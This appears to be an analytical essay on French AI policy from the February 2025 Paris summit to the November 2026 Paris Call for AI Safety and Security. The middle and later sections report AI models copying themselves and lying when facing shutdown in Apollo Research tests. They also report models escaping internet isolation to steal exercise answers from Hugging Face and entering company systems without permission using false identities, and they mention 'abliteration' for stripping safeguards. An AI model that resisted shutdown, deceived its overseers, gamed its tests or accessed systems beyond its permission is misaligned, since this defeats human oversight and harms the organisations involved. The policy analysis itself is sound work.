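In his editorial for the press kit, Macron named risks to the reliability of information, the protection of rights and access for everyone. He mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control in the speech that closed the first day (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, reproduced on the state website Vie publique). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, reported in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science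 fiction from the opening address onwards. He gave no quotation, so this is weak evidence of the president's own opinion.

### The statement and the two refusals

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) runs to about 800 words and concerns only civil uses of AI, as the texts of earlier summits did. Its signatories listed six priorities:

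- access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without market concentration
- good effects on work and growth
- sustainability
- international coordination

The summit statement covers safety in one three-sentence paragraph. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity".

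The Bletchley declaration, which France signed, covered catastrophic harm, alignment with human intent, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Paris statement mentions none of these. It also omits thresholds for severe risk, although ministers, including France's, had promised proposals on them by the time of the summit. The countries did not announce any change in their position on these subjects.

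Fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The signatories include China, India, Japan and all 27 EU members. Six countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Britain's stated reasons were that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" about national security, according to a government spokesman quoted by DW. The American reasons are less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh recorded a common guess that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cited a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental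 effects of AI or the United Nations.

Even if the *Times* report is right, it does not fully explain the silence on existential risk. The statement refers to the United Nations several times and gives a whole paragraph to energy and the environment, so France did not simply accept American terms. It left out the one item on the list that its own envoy did not want to include. The American speech at the summit could not have influenced the statement either, because EU governments had already endorsed it on 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

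J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit on 11 February that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He told the Europeans that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (AP, *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*).

### The €109 billion and the promise to simplify

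Two days earlier, on French television, Macron had announced €109 billion of investment in French AI over the coming years. "It's the equivalent for France of what the United States announced with Stargate," he said in French (Piquard, *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, *Le Monde*). The largest pledge, €30 to €50 billion for a data centre campus, came from the United Arab Emirates. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, promised €20 billion. Mistral was to build one of the data centres. Macron described the money as private. The term applies only loosely to Emirati state-backed funds, but very little of the money was French public spending. According to the press kit, a total of €2.5 billion had been deployed under the national AI strategy since 2018.

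Macron's comparison with Stargate is about right per person, since the United States has five times as many people as France. But it favors France, because he compared all the pledges to France with a single American project.

Most of Macron's speech on 10 February was a sales pitch to investors. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres, produced mostly low-carbon nuclear electricity, and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He praised a new agreement between Mistral and the makers of Peugeot and Citroën cars, and urged European companies to buy European. On regulation, he said Europe was too slow and had to "synchronize with the rest of the world", and he promised, "We will simplify." Data centres and the authorisation of AI products would follow the "Notre-Dame approach", named after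 the cathedral that France had rebuilt on a fixed timetable with streamlined procedures. He did not mention the AI Act by name or say which parts of it he would change.

The next day, shortly after Vance had spoken, Macron appeared to make the opposite case. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). DW reported his reasoning that people would reject AI as unreliable without regulation to make them trust it. He had told *Wired* much the same in 2018. The two speeches are compatible if one sees rules as a means of getting AI adopted. A government should then keep the rules that reassure the public and drop those that delay investors, but it has little reason to adopt rules against a danger the public has not yet noticed.

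This partly supports the geopolitical explanation. Rivalry with the United States clearly accounts for the scale and tone of the announcements. Macron repeatedly compared his figures with American ones and called the summit "a wake-up call for our European strategy". On 12 February a minister, answering a question from the deputy Lopez-Liguori (2025), told the National Assembly that independence and sovereignty were at stake. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, described an event marked by "major power plays". The evidence that DeepSeek influenced the French position is thinner. A strong open-weight model from outside America was good news for anyone who hoped Mistral could catch up, yet Macron did not mention it in his speech of 10 February. Neither event can explain decisions that Bouverot had described on a podcast half a year before. GZERO Media dated the French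 turn towards business to late 2023, when the government fought the AI Act's rules on foundation models.

### The scientific report

On 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit, about 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report. The countries at Bletchley had commissioned it, and France was among some 30 that nominated members of its advisory panel. Nominating a member did not commit France to the report's conclusions. The following edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), says that its own panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy.

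The experts of 2025 found broad agreement that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, but no agreement about the next several years. Some researchers considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. It could be active, with an AI system working to undermine the people in charge of it, or passive, with people handing over decisions until nobody was really checking them. The passive kind is close to what Villani and the Conseil d'État had warned about in their own terms.

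Bouverot's claim of "no evidence of that risk today" is defensible as a description of what AI systems could do in early 2025, but less so as a description of the evidence. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had put several leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it when questioned. The set-up was artificial and the attempts failed, but the results were relevant to whether models might resist control. Bengio thought such results showed that developers were building "systems that have their own goals".

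She also said that the summit should "work from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". But the experts agreed that there was no consensus on future systems. They called this difficulty the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may waste effort on a danger that never comes, and governments that wait for proof may be unprepared. A reader could reasonably conclude from their work that loss of control was not imminent, but nothing in it supported omitting the subject, still less omitting cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which they had firmer evidence. In any case, the report came too late to have caused the change. An interim version of May 2024 had already described the same disagreement.

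### Critics and defenders

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk at the summit "were not so much deprioritised as excised." He said that the organisers relegated discussion of the scientific report to a back room, and that sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels around Paris. By March 2025, twelve companies had published the frameworks promised at Seoul, according to the research organisation METR, but Mistral had not.

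It is fair to say that loss of control was "excised" from the summit, but the word is too strong for cybersecurity. During the summit week, ANSSI published an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems, signed by 19 international partners, and the press kit announced a crisis exercise for 250 to 300 specialists. The trust theme also covered serious risks from malicious use.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had a better argument, that widening the Bletchley series added another general forum and removed the only one that concentrated on the most extreme risks. Governments already discussed the wider effects of AI at the United Nations, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. He thought security would do better in separate, narrow talks, and he did not want India, the next host, to recombine the two agendas.

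Bengio was gentler with the organisers. He supported their aim of spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, but argued that losing control of AI could be severe enough to call for precaution even without scientific agreement. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said that governments needed to move faster. His company competes with Mistral, and a French official could see his warnings as the barrier to entry that the AI Commission suspected. That is a reason to check his claims against other people's evidence, and Bengio, who had no such company to promote, shared his worry.

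MacCarthy (2025) defended the summit in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, an article for Tech Policy Press. He called existential risk a distraction and welcomed the chance to marginalise it for good. He wanted governments to concentrate on what he considered the real dangers of advanced models, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. His position fits poorly with France's, since the Paris statement covers only disinformation among these dangers. He also wrote that such risks "have to be managed at the model level", an approach France had resisted during the AI Act negotiations.

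Pouget had been more sympathetic to the French aims than Ó hÉigeartaigh and more demanding than MacCarthy. Pouget argued that openness and innovation could appeal to the many countries whose main fear was missing out on AI, but that France would have to persuade them it was not just protecting its own would-be champions. It would also need a plan for the risks that went beyond "simply denying the current framing". The plan for public interest AI partly met the first condition, though *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, in the French newsletter cafetech, still described mostly a promotional operation for France. The summit produced little on the second. Afterwards, however, the French Foreign Ministry wrote in a memo that building trust in AI included anticipating "the most extreme risks".

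### INESIA

On 31 January 2025 Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, launched INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. According to LNE (2025), its four members are ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state team of experts on digital regulation. The secretariat for defence and national security, which reports to the prime minister, leads it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Chappaz said that INESIA would help France "to understand intelligence models to build trust", as quoted by Indiplomacy.

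The government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe, but Britain had set up its own institute in 2023, so the claim can be true only of the European Union. The French government created no new legal entity for INESIA and relied on its members' existing staff. Those members had experience of testing AI systems. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, in fields such as language processing and robotics. Testing whether a frontier model conceals its capabilities is newer work, and it depends on access from the developer. The British institute, by contrast, has about 250 people and formal partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that let it test models before release, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*.

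France had therefore begun to build what Institut Montaigne had asked for after Bletchley, while saying publicly that the danger was exaggerated. Progress was slow. In 2026, *AI and Cybersecurity*, by the government's advisory council CIANum, still called for Europe to speed up work on a model-evaluation system built around INESIA. The same year, The Decoder listed security-focused evaluation among Europe's structural weaknesses, along with computing power and the lack of home-grown frontier laboratories.

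## March 2025 to December 2026: from easing rules to the Paris Call on AI safety

At the February summit, Macron had promised to simplify European regulation without saying which parts of the AI Act he would change. In November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany asked the European Union to postpone the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems by twelve months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 and cover uses in which a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as recruitment, credit and policing. The next day, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months.

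This request is hard to reconcile with France's 2023 position that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying models, because the rules France wanted to delay in 2025 were the rules on uses. The French and German governments had a practical argument, since the technical standards setting out how companies should comply were late. But France still gave less weight to the principle of regulating uses in 2025 than it had in 2023.

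France and Germany did not propose changing the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Mistral had earlier sought to delay both sets of rules. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking for a two-year pause. A week later the Commission published its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Mistral promptly said it would sign, but Meta refused.

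The code's safety chapter requires developers whose models carry systemic risk to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mistral therefore signed a text covering loss of control five months after the French organisers had kept the subject off the summit's agenda. Signing added little to its obligations, because the underlying duties were already law.

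### Mistral, the state and the loss of Claude Fable

In September 2025 Mistral also raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The deal valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, about twice its valuation in June 2024. A European industrial shareholder was easier to reconcile with technological sovereignty than Microsoft had been. But Mistral was still only partly independent of American companies, since it was planning a data centre near Paris that would use 18,000 Nvidia chips. Macron had promoted the project at the VivaTech fair in June 2025 alongside Mensch and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang.

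The French state also became a Mistral customer in December 2025, when the armed forces ministry concluded a framework agreement giving the forces and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission access to Mistral's models. Villani had proposed this use of public purchasing in 2018. Apart from any lobbying by Mistral, the agreement gave the government its own reason to want the company to survive and to care whether the company's models were reliable.

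At VivaTech in June 2026, Macron asked Europeans to "prefer European tech" and warned that they would otherwise be consumers of a technology made by others. Europeans had by then lost access to Claude Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, lists this cut-off alongside an AI assistant for civil servants, new French investment and a call for alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

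The cut-off was a practical example of an old worry. Villani had written of "cybercolonies" when the dependence was mostly on office software and data analysis. By 2026 a company could build its daily work on a foreign model, lose access to it, and be unable to restore the service itself, whoever had ordered the interruption. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a copy that a company has already downloaded keeps running on its own machines. That helps explain why Macron combined support for open source with a preference for European suppliers, but the two policies are different, since an American or Chinese open-weight model would protect a French user from a cut-off just as well as one from Mistral.

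### Evian: rules for everyone

In the same week, Macron was asking for stricter international regulation. France hosted the G7 summit of leading industrial democracies at Evian, where leaders and company heads held a working lunch on 17 June. The University of Toronto's *Participants* (2026) lists the lunch's title as "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence".

At the close of the summit, Macron said that nobody could keep ignoring AI's effects on democracies and societies. Digi.no's *Macron* reports that he wanted rules to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who might threaten digital security or society. He said several democratic powers, which he did not name, would start building a platform for common standards, including on data security. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was also at Evian and asked governments not to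 leave their responsibilities to companies like his.

Macron's reasons at Evian concerned what people might do with AI. He had made a similar argument about democracy to *Wired* in 2018, and it did not depend on believing that a model might escape its developer's control. The call for international rules was also compatible with the request to delay European ones. In Toulouse in 2023 he had complained that Europe would bear costs its competitors avoided, and a standard shared with the United States, Britain or Japan would address that complaint.

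### The Security Council and the incidents of July

France's language about the models themselves changed after the summer. France held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, and the Council met at its request on 23 September to discuss AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, by now foreign minister, summoned Altman, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform on which developers share models and data. Altman attended in person and the other two remotely.

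In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot attributed the decision to two series of incidents. Between 9 and 13 July, he wrote, OpenAI models got around the protections that were supposed to isolate them from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. He also cited several versions of Anthropic's Claude, likewise not supposed to have internet access, that entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities.

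Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that when they do, they are a "very real threat". He added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident. In early 2025, Anne Bouverot had said there was no evidence of a risk of loss of control. As digital minister in 2023, Barrot had called the European Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models "excessive".

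The incidents fit poorly with the old French distinction between models and uses. The OpenAI models were working on an exercise inside a restricted environment, so no customer had misused them, and a law that covered only finished applications would not have applied. The incidents do not amount to loss of control in the full sense, since Barrot did not claim that the developers were unable to stop their models.

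Barrot was defending his own initiative and had an interest in presenting the incidents as serious, but other governments described the same kind of behaviour two days before the Council met.

### A call that France did not sign

On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

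The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that capable systems had recently circumvented safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

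France was not among the signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* found its absence conspicuous in a largely European group, but pointed out that not signing is different from opposing. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, had not commented. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India as absent too.

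Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because the French government had called the Security Council meeting that week on much the same subject. It may have preferred to lead its own initiative, or objected to mandatory testing or to a new institution. The text France sponsored seven weeks later was weaker on both points.

In between, on 14 October, Macron devoted a meeting of the defence council to AI. In this council, the president settles military and security questions with a few ministers and senior officials. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, took the meeting as a sign that AI now ranked with nuclear weapons and space. Such meetings are confidential, so this one is better evidence of the importance Macron attached to AI than of what he feared from it. Loupia also noted that companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity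 law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, nearly two years after the European deadline.

### What the Paris Call contains

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some in Paris and some by video. Afterwards he wrote of AI's rapid progress, "As we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security" (as translated in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). The participants' declaration is called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

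The signatories' first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The full text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), focuses this work on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers risks from growing autonomy or "model misalignment, including loss of control". France had accepted similar language at Bletchley and in the ministers' statement at Seoul, then left it out of the 2025 summit statement. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results.

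The second part deals with responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping any model whose operation is "within their control", even one still being trained or used only inside the company. Including internal use matters because the behaviour Barrot described occurred before any customer was involved. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

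The words "within their control" limit the promise on shutdown. For an open-weight developer such as Mistral, the commitment has little effect once other people run copies on their own machines. The signatories separately recognised the risk from people who remove a model's safeguards, and mentioned "abliteration", a technique that alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They acknowledged that it was important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but promised no particular measure.

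The third part concerns warnings. Governments and companies want rapid alert systems and a common way of classifying incidents, so that they can share information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Governments also promise whistleblowers, including company employees, confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
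|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory testing before release, plus independent evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| International body | Explore an institution for standards and verification | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when models cross them | None |
| Shutdown | No specific commitment | Mechanisms for operations within the developer's control |
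| Incidents | Shared reporting | Rapid alerts, common classification, protection for whistleblowers |
| France | Absent at launch | Host and signatory |

The Paris Call is not entirely consistent on testing. In a general clause, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation by third parties. A later clause, on what developers themselves must do, adds the qualification "where appropriate". A company that wanted to refuse an outside test would presumably rely on the later clause.

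In their introduction, the signatories credit earlier work, including the Seoul commitments, Evian, the Security Council meeting and the Finnish and Norwegian call. France thus credited a call it had not signed in September. The list does not include the Paris summit of February 2025.

### Who signed, and the complaint that it lacks teeth

The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names six countries, which are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and Stanciuc also lists Sakana AI. The Dutch list deserves more weight on the governments because one of the signatories published it, but whether Sakana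 AI signed remains unclear.

How much France achieved depends on which list is right. All five of its partners on the shorter list had already backed the September call, so if that list is right, Macron mostly gathered governments that were already persuaded. If Britain and Japan signed, he won over two important AI countries that had stayed out before. Germany and Spain, which supported the September call, are on neither list.

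The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The call therefore lacks the two leading AI powers and some of the largest developers. An alert system works badly if the laboratories most likely to have an incident do not belong to it, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents Barrot described, do belong to this one.

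CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no deadlines, shared limits on risk or penalties. Barrot had complained that the July incidents happened even though the companies had already promised to secure their models better, and France responded by obtaining more promises. The Paris Call came 21 months after the 2025 summit and still does not include the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had promised for that summit.

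A defender of the Paris Call could reply that its promises are more specific than those of Bletchley, and that a stricter text would have attracted fewer companies. In the European Union, developers also have binding duties under the AI Act, so the Call is not the only constraint on them there. This defence is fairly good, although France tried to keep those duties out of the Act in 2023.

### The second Paris call

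Three weeks later, Macron returned to the subject of investment. On 2 December, the day of a "Tech Creators" summit in Paris, he announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for sovereign European AI research, which the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls historic. The presidency published another "Paris call" the same day, this time for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness.

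Macron asked for more public and private money for AI and warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He wanted Europe to keep up with the United States and China, neither of which had signed his declaration on safety.
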